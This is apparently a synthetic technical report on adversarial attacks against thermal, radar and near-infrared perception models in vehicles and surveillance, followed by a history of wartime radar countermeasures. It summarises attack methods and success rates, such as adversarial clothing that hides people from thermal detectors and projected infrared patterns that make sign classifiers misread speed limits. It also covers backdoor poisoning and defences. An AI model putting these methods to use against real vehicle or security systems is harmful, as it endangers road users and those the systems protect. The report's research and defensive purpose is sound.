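# Adversarial robustness of infrared, radar and multispectral AI perception in vehicles and surveillance

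## How thermal cameras, radar and multispectral sensors see, and how models read them

Adversarial robustness is how well a trained model keeps giving correct answers when someone has deliberately designed its input to cause errors. Most research on it concerns visible-light photographs. Models that interpret thermal, radar, lidar and multispectral data can also be fooled, but in different ways, because their input depends on heat, echoes and surface chemistry as well as appearance.

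These sensors are useful where an ordinary camera does badly, such as at night, in fog, through cloud, or when a machine needs to know how fast something is moving. Radar is the most established of them on the road. *RaMOD* (Fang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists adaptive cruise control, blind-spot detection, collision warning and automatic emergency braking among radar's standard uses. Thermal cameras are rarer in vehicles. Gasgoo's *Didi & Raytron Advance Thermal Imaging for Next-Gen Robotaxis in 2026* (2026) describes the R2, a mass-produced robotaxi developed by the Chinese company Didi and the carmaker GAC Aion. It carries a thermal camera alongside a suite of 33 sensors. The camera's maker, Raytron, supplied the text, so its statement that the camera detects reliably in darkness and bad weather is a sales claim.

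Outside vehicles, thermal cameras and ground radar watch fences and borders, since a warm body stands out at night and radar picks up movement across open ground. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, describe intrusion detection and authentication inside buildings using radar or ordinary Wi-Fi signals. Airport body scanners use millimetre waves, which pass through clothing and reflect from skin and anything against it. Radar satellites image the ground day and night. Chen and Chu (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, group them with aircraft and drones as systems that view their targets from above. They note that aircraft have little spare computing power and so carry smaller models, which they consider easier to fool.

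### What a thermal camera records

An ordinary camera needs a lamp or the sun. A thermal camera does not, because every object above absolute zero emits infrared radiation, and the scene itself is the source. How much a surface emits depends on two things, its temperature and its emissivity, which is the fraction of the ideal thermal radiation for that temperature that the surface actually gives off. Usamentiaga, Venegas and colleagues (2014), in *Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement and Non-Destructive Testing*, give the relation, the Stefan–Boltzmann law, as

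W = ε σ T⁴

where W is the power emitted per unit of area, ε the emissivity (between 0 and 1), σ a constant of nature and T the temperature in kelvin, counted from absolute zero.

The power a surface emits rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Skin at 37°C (310 K) is less than 6% hotter in absolute terms than a wall at 20°C (293 K), but at equal emissivity it emits about 25% more radiation across all wavelengths. Within the band that most thermal cameras use, about 8 to 14 micrometres, the gap is closer to 30%. Designers chose this band because objects near room temperature emit most strongly at around 10 micrometres and because air lets these wavelengths through, whereas it absorbs nearly everything between 5 and 7.5 micrometres. Usamentiaga and colleagues put the smallest temperature difference that a typical camera can register at 0.02 to 0.05°C. The difference between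 the skin and the wall is hundreds of times larger.

The trouble is that the camera measures radiation and not temperature, and some of the radiation comes from elsewhere. An opaque surface reflects whatever it does not absorb, and a surface that emits poorly also absorbs poorly, so its reflectivity is 1 − ε. The air in between absorbs a little and emits a little of its own. *Effects of Ambient Temperature and Relative Humidity on Subsurface Defect Detection*, a study of concrete inspection, writes out the whole sum:

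W(total) = ε τ σ T(object)⁴ + (1 − ε) τ σ T(surroundings)⁴ + (1 − τ) σ T(air)⁴

Here τ is the fraction of radiation that the air transmits. The camera measures the total on the left. To calculate the object's temperature from that total, someone has to supply ε, τ and the other two temperatures.

A camera that skips this correction reports an apparent temperature, which *A Review of Thermal Spectral Imaging Methods* defines as the temperature of an ideal emitter that would produce the same signal. This can differ greatly from the surface's actual temperature. For example, a surface at 37°C in a 20°C room, viewed from close enough that the air has little effect, has an apparent temperature of about 36°C if its emissivity is 0.95, but only about 25°C if its emissivity is 0.3. The second reading is lower because the surface emits only 30% as much radiation as an ideal emitter at 37°C and reflects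 70% of the radiation that reaches it from the cooler room.

Emissivity is also hard to guess from an object's appearance. *Material-Segmented Per-Pixel Emissivity Correction for Thermographic Anomaly Detection* (2026), a study of heritage buildings and statues, gives values of 0.15 to 0.35 for polished metal and 0.85 to 0.98 for weathered outdoor metal. Applying the polished value to a weathered statue produces spurious double-digit corrections, because recovering the temperature means dividing by emissivity, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error.

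A thermal image also depends on sunlight, contact and conduction over the preceding minutes or hours. A warm hand leaves a print on a desk, and a radiator stays bright in the image after somebody turns it off. *VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) presents a sensor simulator for robots, built partly because existing simulators give each surface a fixed temperature. In the *VisionSIM* simulation, cups of ceramic, steel and aluminium filled with the same hot tea look different within four seconds, because heat spreads through aluminium almost fifty times as fast as through ceramic.

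A thermal image gives a model one brightness value per pixel. That value can be the same for a warm surface and for a cool one that emits well or reflects something warm, so the model relies on learned patterns of brightness that usually belong to people and cars. This usually works because people are warm and their surroundings are mostly cooler, but it depends on new scenes resembling the training scenes.

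### How a radar measures range and speed

Radar supplies its own energy. The common vehicle type transmits continuously at a frequency that climbs steadily for a few tens of microseconds, drops back and climbs again. Engineers call each climb a chirp. An echo from an object at range R has travelled there and back, so it arrives 2R/c later, with c the speed of light. In that time the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. The radar mixes the outgoing signal with the echo and keeps the difference between them, the beat frequency:

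beat frequency = 2 × range × sweep rate ÷ speed of light

*The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors* (Iovescu and Rao, 2020), a primer from the chipmaker Texas Instruments, uses an example chirp that starts at 77 gigahertz and climbs 4 gigahertz in 40 microseconds, or 100 megahertz every microsecond. If a car is 30 metres ahead, the signal takes 0.2 microseconds to travel there and back. The chirp climbs 20 megahertz in that time, so the beat frequency is 20 megahertz. A car at 60 metres would give a beat frequency of 40 megahertz. With both cars present, the radar receives both tones at once, and a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, turns them into two peaks. The smallest difference in distance at which two objects still produce separate peaks depends only on the chirp's bandwidth, the range of frequencies it covers. It equals the speed of light divided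 by twice the bandwidth, which is 3.75 centimetres here.

The radar measures speed by comparing the phase of the echo (its position within the wave's cycle) from one chirp to the next. If the same car approaches at 10 metres per second, it comes 0.4 millimetres nearer in the 40 microseconds between chirps. This changes the beat frequency too little to detect, but it shortens the path there and back by 0.8 millimetres. That is a fifth of the roughly 4-millimetre wavelength, so the phase shifts by a fifth of a cycle, or 72 degrees.

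Phase repeats every full turn, so a shift of more than half a turn looks like a smaller shift the other way. With these settings, the radar therefore misreads any closing speed above 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres per hour. On the road, Fang and colleagues recorded an oncoming vehicle that was closing at 25.8 metres per second but appeared in their data to be receding at 20.6. Their software has to work out which readings have wrapped round in this way. Even when it works properly, a radar measures only the part of an object's motion that lies along the line of sight, so a car crossing straight in front of a stationary radar has almost no measurable speed. When the radar itself is moving, parked cars and buildings also have a speed relative to it.

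The radar finds direction by comparing the phase of one echo across several antennas. It records echo strengths in a three-dimensional grid of range, direction and speed, called the radar cube. Most vehicle systems discard nearly all of this grid. *RadarXFormer* (2026) describes the usual step, in which an algorithm keeps only the peaks that rise far enough above the local noise. A weak echo can therefore be lost before it reaches any trained model. In one frame that Fang and colleagues show, 12.5 million cells are reduced to 262 points, 157 of which belong to stationary objects.

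### Synthetic aperture radar, lidar and many-band cameras

A radar antenna small enough for an aircraft or satellite produces a blurred image on its own. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces a sharper one by combining the echoes collected along the flight path, which simulates an antenna as long as that path. The image looks like a grainy photograph, but its brightness shows echo strength. Surfaces that reflect the signal back towards the antenna appear bright, and smooth ones that deflect it elsewhere appear dark, whatever their colour. According to Chen and Chu, recognition in these images relies on reflectivity, shape and size.

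Lidar measures distance with laser light, in most vehicles by timing short pulses in the near infrared. Unlike a thermal camera, it detects reflected light, so the target's temperature does not affect the measurement. The output is a point cloud, a list of positions in three dimensions. Lidar ranges are precise, but Jungerman and colleagues list errors that occur without an attacker. In lidars that count single photons, each detector stops registering light for an instant after a photon arrives, so in strong light it misses later photons and the estimated distance is too short. A retroreflector, the kind of surface that makes road signs shine in headlights, can produce a phantom obstacle in front of itself.

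Multispectral cameras record several wavelength bands, and hyperspectral cameras record many narrow ones. Each pixel is a list of numbers that gives a rough spectrum of the light the surface reflects. A leaf and a painted panel that look the same green to the eye may differ sharply in the near infrared, which is why Jungerman and colleagues list material and chemical composition as what such sensors can recover. If a multispectral image includes a thermal band, that band measures radiation the surface emits, while the others measure light it reflects.

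### From measurements to boxes and scores

The usual tool for turning sensor data into a description such as "pedestrian, twelve metres, left" is a detector, a neural network that returns a list of boxes. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes the output for a camera as a set of triples, each containing a box, a class label and a confidence score. For lidar, the boxes are three-dimensional. Fang and colleagues draw their boxes in the radar cube, so each box spans an interval of range, angle and speed.

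Training is broadly the same for every sensor. People or other software mark the correct boxes around objects in thousands of recordings. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's predictions are, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss. The network learns from whatever distinguishes the marked examples, including accidents of how the data were collected, rather than from programmed rules such as "people are warm" or "trucks are long".

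A detector proposes many more boxes than there are objects, most of them with low scores, and the system discards every box below a confidence threshold. For example, a thermal detector might score a pedestrian at 0.62 and a warm drain cover, wrongly labelled a pedestrian, at 0.41. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the pedestrian and discards the drain cover. At 0.3 the vehicle may brake for the drain cover, and at 0.7 the system discards the pedestrian as well. In general, no threshold removes both kinds of error, and the choice depends on the consequences of each. A missed pedestrian may die, while a guard who gets forty false alarms a night stops looking at them.

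An attack can hide a pedestrian from a detector by pushing the pedestrian's score just below the detection threshold. A fall from 0.62 to 0.49 is enough at a threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.4. The score should not be read as a probability, since ordinary training does not guarantee that boxes scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. The effect of a missed detection depends on the rest of the vehicle, because software follows detections from frame to frame and most automated vehicles use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate. Khan and colleagues stress that each later stage relies on the output of the one before, so an error in perception can lead to hard braking or a collision.

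Researchers usually report a detector's quality as mean average precision (mAP), which doesn't require choosing a single confidence threshold. They lower the threshold step by step, record at each step what share of the boxes is correct and what share of the real objects the detector has found, and average the result over the whole range and over all classes. Fang and colleagues report an mAP of 80.8% for their radar detector, counting a box as correct if its overlap with the true box makes up at least 30% of the space the two cover together. They also cite an earlier test in which a radar detector's mAP fell from 38.0 to 29.1 when its developers withheld the speed measurements, which suggests how heavily such a model relies on them. mAP is useful for comparing models, but a buyer can't use it to work out how often the system will miss somebody at the threshold it ships with.

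### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that networks which classified images very well could be made to mislabel them by changes usually too small to see. The researchers took an image x that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give that label to x + r. They found such a change every time, for every network they studied. In one randomly chosen set of altered images, all of which looked normal, the network labelled every image an ostrich. The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples.

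The networks in the paper were much more sensitive to tailored changes than to random noise. For one small network trained on handwritten digits, tailored changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors in 5% of cases. Testing a model against rain, grain and blur is therefore a poor way to predict how it will perform when someone chooses the disturbance deliberately.

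Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial inputs as rare pockets that random sampling almost never hits. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued for a simpler explanation, that networks behave too much like weighted sums. Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and every pixel changes by 0.01, too little to see. Changes with random signs mostly cancel and move the score by about 1, but if each change has the same sign as its weight, they add up and move the score by 100. This gap widens as the number of inputs grows.

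Szegedy and colleagues also found in 2013 that adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. They made examples for one digit classifier and tested them on others with different designs and, in a separate test, on networks trained on entirely different images. Many still worked, but in the first test the error rate ranged from 2% to 87% across pairs of classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues offered what they saw as the first explanation: if networks trained for the same task come to resemble the same weighted sum, a change that misleads one should often mislead another.

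Chen and Chu define an adversarial example in the now usual way, as an input that lies within some small distance of the original and that the model gets wrong. For a camera on a pole or a radar in a bumper, the definition must also account for the sensor, because the attacker seldom has access to the stored image. Chen and Chu write the image as the output of a sensing process applied to the objects in the scene. A physical attacker changes the objects, or the signal on its way to the sensor, and the sensing process determines how much of the change reaches the model. Ink that alters a photograph, for example, may have no effect on a thermal infrared image. The size of a change in the image also no longer indicates how noticeable it is to people, since a change that is obvious in a thermal image can be invisible to a passer-by.

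### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's design and weights, and can therefore calculate how changing any input value would change the score, which made the 2013 search possible. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge, but may be able to send the model inputs and observe its outputs, or may build a substitute model, find adversarial examples that fool it, and rely on some of them also fooling the target model.

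White-box tests are still worth running on systems whose weights are secret. They come closer to the worst case, and the weights may not stay secret, since a supplier may sell the same model to many customers or build it from one that anybody can download. A white-box result is weaker evidence that an outsider without the weights could carry out the same attack, and given the spread from 2% to 87%, it isn't safe to assume that a substitute model will do. With thermal cameras and radar, the final decision also depends on steps such as contrast adjustment, the rule that picks radar peaks and the confidence threshold, so an attacker with a perfect copy of the network may still have to guess at these.

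## What separates countermeasures, adversarial examples and backdoors

A thermal camera may fail to report someone climbing a warehouse fence for several reasons. The intruder may have used a countermeasure that hid their body heat, leaving the camera almost nothing to record. They may have used an adversarial example, such as clothing that showed up clearly in the image but pushed the detector's score below its threshold. Or somebody may have planted a backdoor by tampering with the training data months earlier, so that the detector ignores anyone carrying a particular object. No alarm sounds in any of these cases, but the remedies differ. A better camera might help against hidden heat and a better model against misleading clothing, but tampered training data calls for a check on whoever supplied it.

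Countermeasures, adversarial examples and backdoors can be distinguished by what the attacker changes (the scene, the signal or the training data), what fails as a result, and when the attacker has to act. In a measurement failure, the recorded data no longer contain enough information for any model to get the right answer. In an interpretation failure, the information is there but the model still gets the answer wrong.

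| | What the attacker changes | What fails | When the attacker must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | The scene, by hiding the target or matching it to its background | Measurement | Before the target comes into view |
| Jamming | The signal, by drowning it in unwanted energy | Measurement | While the sensor is operating |
| Spoofing | The signal, by adding a false one that the sensor accepts as real | Measurement | While the sensor is operating, often in step with it |
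| Adversarial evasion | The scene or the signal, in a way designed to mislead a model | Interpretation | In advance for the design, then whenever the target is in view |
| Backdoor activation | The training data or the model, and later the scene | Interpretation | During development, and again when the trigger appears |

Concealment, jamming and spoofing are traditional military countermeasures, and they can work whether a person or a neural network reads the sensor's output. Han and colleagues divide radio sensing into four stages: collecting the signal, cleaning it up, extracting features such as range and speed, and making a prediction. Jamming and spoofing corrupt the data at collection. An adversarial change has to survive collection and cleaning to affect the later stages, where the trained model works. In one of their examples, adding interference too slight to notice to Wi-Fi measurements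 makes a gesture recogniser misclassify gestures.

Timing affects how hard an attack is. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, point out that jamming a moving vehicle's camera requires aiming at it precisely in real time. An attacker can place an adversarial pattern on an object in advance. A backdoor requires access much earlier, but the attacker may then need only an everyday object to trigger it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cite a face-recognition experiment in which the triggers included sunglasses and earrings. Sunglasses would not have this effect on a model trained on clean data, so one possible test for telling a backdoor from an adversarial example is to show the suspect object to a similar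 model trained on trusted data.

### The random-placement control

Anything worn over a warm body hides some heat and also makes a pattern in the thermal image, and either effect could cause a detector to miss the wearer. To separate the two, researchers compare ordinary clothing, clothing with added material placed at random, and clothing with the same amount of that material arranged to defeat the model. The miss rate for ordinary clothing is the baseline. The increase from ordinary clothing to random placement measures the effect of the material without any design, and the further increase from random to designed placement measures the effect of the design. If random placement works as well as designed placement, the result is ordinary concealment, regardless of how the design was produced.

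*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found indoor miss rates of about 80% for clothing with a designed arrangement of material, 27% for a random arrangement and 7% for ordinary clothing, so most of the effect came from how the material was arranged. In simulations, adding material beyond a certain amount made the clothing slightly less effective, which suggests that it doesn't work by hiding heat. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) also used random-pattern and ordinary clothing as controls, for detectors that combine visible and thermal images.

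The random-patch control is limited because the patches hide heat but also break up the body's outline, so the result doesn't measure concealment alone. A single random arrangement may also be unusually good or bad, and testing several would give a fairer baseline. The control also doesn't prove that the person was still visible in the data, which somebody has to check by looking at the images. Zhu and colleagues marked the people in every thermal image by hand, which suggests that the figures could still be found, although the annotators had an easier job than a guard because they knew somebody was present.

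### Cases near the boundaries

A blanket that blocks all of a person's heat and matches the background temperature is concealment. The thermal image contains no trace of the person, so retraining the detector can't help. Such a blanket is hard to make. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* that insulation and cooling usually leave some signal, if only because people have to breathe. A blanket much colder than its surroundings also stands out as a dark shape.

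In their tests, fully insulated clothing lowered a detector's average precision (the single-class version of mAP) by 22.8%. Applying the same insulation to only parts of the clothing lowered it more, by 28.3% in a random pattern and 64.6% in a designed one. One likely reason is that an evenly cold torso keeps the outline of a person.

A decoy is harder to categorize because the sensor measures the scene accurately but the model's answer is still wrong. Suppose an army heats an inflatable tank until a thermal camera records the shape and temperature of a real one. An experienced analyst would also call it a tank. If the image contains nothing that distinguishes the decoy from a real tank, no model could do better with it, so this counts as a measurement failure under the definition above. The remedy is more information, perhaps from radar or another angle. Flares and chaff, the burning decoys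 and clouds of metal strips that aircraft release, exploit the same weakness.

A human analyst is a useful but imperfect benchmark. Nobody can read a raw radar cube by eye, and a model may detect differences in a thermal image that people miss. Running several models on the same recording is often more informative, because if some of them get the right answer, the recording contained the information needed to reach it.

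Two ordinary car radars can interfere with each other without an attacker. When the cars meet, one radar's transmissions can raise the noise in the other and hide weak echoes, as jamming would. More rarely, the two frequency sweeps line up closely enough for the receiving radar to register an object that doesn't exist, as it might under spoofing. The failures are the same as in an attack, and so are many of the remedies. Accidental interference depends on traffic, so a manufacturer can estimate from road tests how often it occurs, but those tests are a poor guide to the likelihood of an attack because an attacker can choose the junction and the moment.

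### Near-infrared light and ordinary cameras

The most awkward case involves near-infrared light, which people cannot see but ordinary camera sensors can record. A thermal camera would not register it. A filter can block it, but Zimmer and colleagues report that many carmakers leave the filter out because it adds cost, makes the camera worse in low light and hampers the detection of lane markings.

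Zimmer and colleagues projected patterned near-infrared light onto real traffic signs to make models misread or overlook them, while the signs looked unchanged to people. In one test, they tried to make a model read a speed limit of 100 as 30. Outdoors, with a stationary camera, the attack succeeded 70% to 100% of the time, depending on the sign and the intended error. When the camera was in a car driving past at 30 kilometres per hour, the model made the intended error in 84% to 98% of video frames. The models read the signs correctly under a plain spot of infrared light, so the errors came from the pattern rather than from the extra light alone.

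These results come from tests on publicly available models, not any carmaker's, using a camera with no infrared filter. The physical tests were done at up to about 1,100 lux, roughly the light of a heavily overcast day. In simulation, the attack's success rate against a priority-road sign fell from 95% at 2,000 lux to 20% at 5,000, and full daylight usually exceeds 10,000. The team reported its findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi.

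In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) pursued the same aim with a near-infrared display that an attacker can switch on and off remotely. They call the attack "triggered", but it is not a backdoor, because they did not alter the models' training. With the display in place but switched off, both of their main classifiers read the signs correctly, except for a few errors by one classifier in tests with smaller displays. When the display was switched on at an arbitrary position in front of a stop sign, the error rate was about 5% or less at distances of 5 and 10 metres, compared with 41% to 100% at the position chosen for the attack.

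At 20 metres, however, the arbitrary position fooled one classifier in every image when the display showed a full circle. By the same reasoning as the random-placement control, choosing the position added nothing in that test. The light may have covered too much of a sign that was already small in the image.

Kühr and colleagues also tested other models on their recordings. At 5 metres, most of these still recognised the stop sign, including several that failed completely at 20 metres. The close-range images therefore contained enough information to identify the sign, and the failure at that distance was one of interpretation. However, the most effective remedy was to add an infrared filter to the camera, which removed the pattern from the picture when the researchers tested it on the same type of image sensor.

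Software changes were less effective than the filter. In Zimmer and colleagues' digital tests, adversarial training, which retrains a model on correctly labelled adversarial examples, reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to 63%. A check that counts the shapes on a sign reduced it to about 2% when the camera was stationary and 25% when it was moving. The filter removes the problem but causes some loss of night vision, so a carmaker has to weigh that loss against the incomplete protection that software provides.

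### Matching the remedy to the failure

In general, a measurement failure calls for a better sensor and an interpretation failure calls for a better model, though the near-infrared case shows that this rule shouldn't be applied too strictly. The wrong remedy can make things worse. If engineers train a detector to report people whose heat never reached the camera, it will learn to report people without evidence and raise false alarms on empty scenes. If they respond to adversarial clothing by buying a thermal camera with finer resolution, the new camera may just record the misleading pattern more clearly. Even when a better model is the right remedy, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary data, as Vassilev and colleagues note.

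Neither remedy deals with a backdoor. A backdoored model can pass every acceptance test, because a well-chosen trigger is rare in normal use and the testers don't know what it is. Searching the training data may not reveal the backdoor either. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data unless the defender makes some assumption about the attack. Buyers therefore need to know where the data came from and who could alter them. They need the same assurance about the training process, since an attacker can also plant a backdoor through the training code, particularly when a developer outsources the training.

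### The NIST taxonomy and its fit with sensors

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An evasion attack alters a deployed model's input to cause an error, while a poisoning attack takes place during training. They describe backdoor poisoning as the only attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the data the model later receives, which agrees with the last row of the table above. As of early December 2026, NIST had not published a newer edition of Vassilev and colleagues' report.

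The taxonomy is less useful for sensors. It lists lidar, synthetic aperture radar, infrared and hyperspectral data under "image" in a single parenthesis, and that list omits automotive radar. It defines multimodal models as those that combine human channels of sensation such as vision and touch, which poorly describes a vehicle that combines radar with lidar. Jamming could count as what the taxonomy calls an availability breakdown, but the only ways it gives to cause one are poisoning and inputs that waste computing power, not blinding a sensor. The taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks, so it excludes accidental interference between two radars.

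Evasion in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy is broader than adversarial evasion in this report. Their real-world examples include a man who, according to US prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition service. A good wig might also fool a human clerk, which would make it an ordinary disguise. They also describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which attackers mostly used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images. Counting such cases as evasion makes sense for a security team that wants to stop fraud, but it doesn't show whether the model has a weakness that people don't share.

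The taxonomy's biggest gap is that it does not separate altering stored data from changing the scene or the signal, which is usually all that a physical attacker can do. It describes the attacker's capability, "testing data control", as adding perturbations to the samples that the model receives. Vassilev and colleagues do discuss physical attacks, but their main examples, printed spectacle frames and stickers on road signs, target ordinary cameras. A supplier could therefore test a detector only on altered stored thermal images and still truthfully report having tested it against evasion.

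## How military radar and infrared sensing came to resist countermeasures

Armed forces have had to deal with deception of their sensors for more than eighty years, nearly all of it done by manipulating the scene or the signal. Much of the record from the Second World War and Vietnam is now public. It covers countermeasures and counter-countermeasures, which are the features and practices that keep a sensor useful despite countermeasures.

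### Chaff over Hamburg

On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped bundles of thin aluminium strips, code-named Window and now known as chaff. Such strips reflect radar strongly if their length suits the radar's wavelength, and a drifting cloud of them can return as much energy as an aircraft. German screens filled with false echoes, searchlights swept aimlessly, and ground controllers lost track of the bombers and could not guide night fighters to them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* (2007) reports that the British lost 57 aircraft in 2,355 sorties over three night raids, or 2.4%, compared with about 6% on earlier raids against Hamburg.

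The advantage may have begun to shrink within days. HISTORY.com's *Operation Gomorrah is launched* puts the first night's losses at 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5%. That leaves 45 losses in the other 1,564 sorties, or 2.9%. Three nights are too few to prove that the defenders were adapting, but they did adapt. *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA* (Price, 1985), a doctoral thesis based on wartime records and interviews with participants, describes how the German air force switched from close ground control of each night fighter to looser control.

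It also modified the Würzburg, the radar that aimed its anti-aircraft guns. One modification, Würzlaus, used the Doppler effect, the shift in an echo's frequency when the target moves towards or away from the radar. An aircraft produces a much larger shift than a cloud of chaff, which soon slows to the speed of the wind. Another, Nürnberg, let the operator tell aircraft from chaff by listening through headphones for the flutter that turning propellers give an echo. Both were in wide use by November 1943, four months after Hamburg.

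Neither worked in heavy chaff, and the Allies dropped more of it. American bombers based in England used 40 tons in February 1944 and 355 tons in May. Doppler filtering can also remove an aircraft along with the chaff if the aircraft is flying across the radar's line of sight, because it then has almost no Doppler shift. Conversely, the filter may fail to remove chaff that is moving with the wind. A few German sets later received an extra control to compensate for the wind.

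### Changing frequency

Chaff cut for one wavelength does little against a radar that uses a much longer one, and a jammer tuned to one frequency does nothing at another. After chaff had made the radar in their night fighters almost useless, the Germans replaced it with a set that worked at a far lower frequency. Allied intelligence failed to notice the new radar for several months because its signals resembled those of a familiar early-warning radar.

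The change also defeated Tuba, an American jammer built to blind the old night-fighter radar from the English coast. Tuba weighed more than 170 tons and filled six large lorries and two trailers. By the time it was ready, the old radar had nearly gone out of service. British operators still switched Tuba on many times, but Price found no mention in surviving German records that could be linked to it.

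Frequency changes helped the Würzburg less. A modification called Wismar let a good crew shift frequency within a band in under a minute, but the crew then had to readjust Würzlaus, which took much longer. Operators facing both chaff and jamming, as most did by 1944, could not easily use both remedies together. Most sets did not have an improved replacement for Würzlaus that allowed this until early 1945. Each modification had presumably looked good when engineers tested it against the problem it was meant to solve.

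Repeated urgent modifications to old sets also took German engineers away from work on microwave radar, which operated at much higher frequencies than the Allied jammers covered. Price regards microwave radar as the real solution, and the Germans had wanted it since capturing a British example early in 1943, but only one complete microwave station for aiming guns saw operational use before the war ended. The Allies had more resources to spare. When German jamming and chaff troubled an American gun-aiming radar at the Anzio beachhead in Italy in 1944, twenty microwave sets arrived soon afterwards.

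### Noise jamming and burn-through

A noise jammer transmits random energy at the radar's frequency. The echo still arrives, but it no longer stands out. The defence against this depends partly on distance, because a jammer carried by the target loses its advantage as the target approaches. The radar's energy spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back, while the jamming makes only a one-way trip:

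echo received = A ÷ R⁴

jamming received = B ÷ R²

echo ÷ jamming = (A ÷ B) ÷ R²

R is the range. A combines the radar's power with how well the target reflects, and B combines the jammer's power with how much of it the receiver lets in. Halving the range makes the echo 16 times as strong and the jamming 4 times as strong, so the echo becomes 4 times as strong relative to the jamming. The burn-through range is the distance within which the echo is strong enough for the radar to detect the target despite the jamming. Suppose a radar needs an echo as strong as the jamming, and the two are equal at 20 kilometres. At 10 kilometres the echo is four times as strong as the jamming, and at 40 kilometres it is a quarter as strong.

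A jammer therefore shortens the range at which a radar can detect a target, known as the burn-through range, but does not hide the target at closer range. When the target carries the jammer, quadrupling the jammer's power halves the burn-through range, as does cutting the target's reflection to a quarter. When a separate aircraft jams from a fixed distance, the received jamming stays constant while the target's echo rises sixteenfold with each halving of its range, so quadrupling the jammer's power shortens the burn-through range by only about 30%.

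Engineers describe the value of a defensive feature by its counter-countermeasure improvement factor:

improvement factor = jamming power needed with the feature ÷ jamming power needed without it

The effect on the radar must be the same in both cases. For a target carrying its own jammer, the burn-through range grows with the square root of this factor. A feature with a factor of 100 would increase the burn-through range from 20 kilometres to 200, provided the radar could detect the target at that distance without jamming.

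A feature's improvement factor depends on the kind of jamming it faces. Carpet, the American jammer used against the Würzburg radar, covered a narrow range of frequencies, so crews tuned the jammers in a formation to slightly different frequencies to cover the whole band together. When the Germans added a second band, the span from the lowest to the highest frequency more than tripled. Against jammers that spread their power evenly over that span, the second band gave an improvement factor of more than three. The Americans then built a simple receiver that let an operator find the frequency of the radar tracking the formation and tune a Carpet to it. An operator who could do this quickly eliminated most of the gain.

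A similar calculation works for chaff. The Germans claimed that Würzlaus could track an aircraft when the chaff echo had three times the amplitude of the aircraft's echo. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so if an unmodified set failed once the two echoes were equal, the improvement factor was about nine. They claimed that a later device could handle fifteen to twenty times the amplitude, or a factor of 225 to 400, but only about 125 sets had it when the war ended.

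### Jamming from the side, and false echoes

A radar antenna receives best in the direction it points, but it also picks up some energy from other directions through weaker responses called sidelobes. Signals from a strong jammer well off to one side can enter through a sidelobe and appear to come from in front. Sidelobe blanking, a later remedy found in most radar textbooks, adds a small second antenna that receives about equally from all directions. If a pulse is stronger in the small antenna than in the main one, it must have come from the side, and the receiver discards it.

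Blanking works well against occasional pulses. Continuous noise would make the receiver discard everything, so engineers handle it with a different circuit that estimates the unwanted signal and subtracts it. An opponent can also exploit blanking by sending pulses from the side so that the radar discards real echoes arriving at the same moment. Neither circuit helps when the jammer is on the target, because the antenna is then pointed straight at the jammer.

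Noise jamming alerts the operator that someone is interfering. A deceptive jammer instead receives the radar's pulse and sends back a copy that looks like an echo. If it delays each copy slightly more than the last, a radar that is tracking the aircraft automatically may follow the false echo away from the real one. By 1945 American engineers were also developing repeaters that gave a radar a false direction for its target. Chaff and noise could deceive on a larger scale. Air University's *The Unsung Heroes of Electronic Warfare in WWII* describes an American squadron that used them to hide real bomber formations and to create phantom ones.

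A radar can counter a jammer that replays copies of its pulses by varying the transmitted pulse, so that a copy of an old pulse no longer matches. It can also track the front edge of the echo, because a copy made on board the aircraft arrives slightly after the true reflection. A more general method is to compare radars in different places. A delayed copy makes each radar see a false aircraft behind the real one, and because the radars look along different lines, the false positions don't coincide. The comparison requires a working link between the radars, and it does little if the same jammer has blinded them all.

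Combining two radars at a single site can also help against jamming. Late in the war the Germans mounted parts of an early-warning radar on a larger version of the Würzburg. If jamming blocked the Würzburg's frequencies, gunners could still aim roughly by using the Würzburg to take a rough bearing on the jammer and the other radar to measure the range.

### Flares, lamps and lasers

Early heat-seeking missiles tracked their target with a single infrared detector and formed no image of it. A patterned disc spun in front of the detector and chopped the incoming radiation into pulses, from which the missile's electronics calculated how far the heat source was from the centre of view. The missile steered towards the strongest source of radiation, so it would follow a falling flare that outshone the target's engine.

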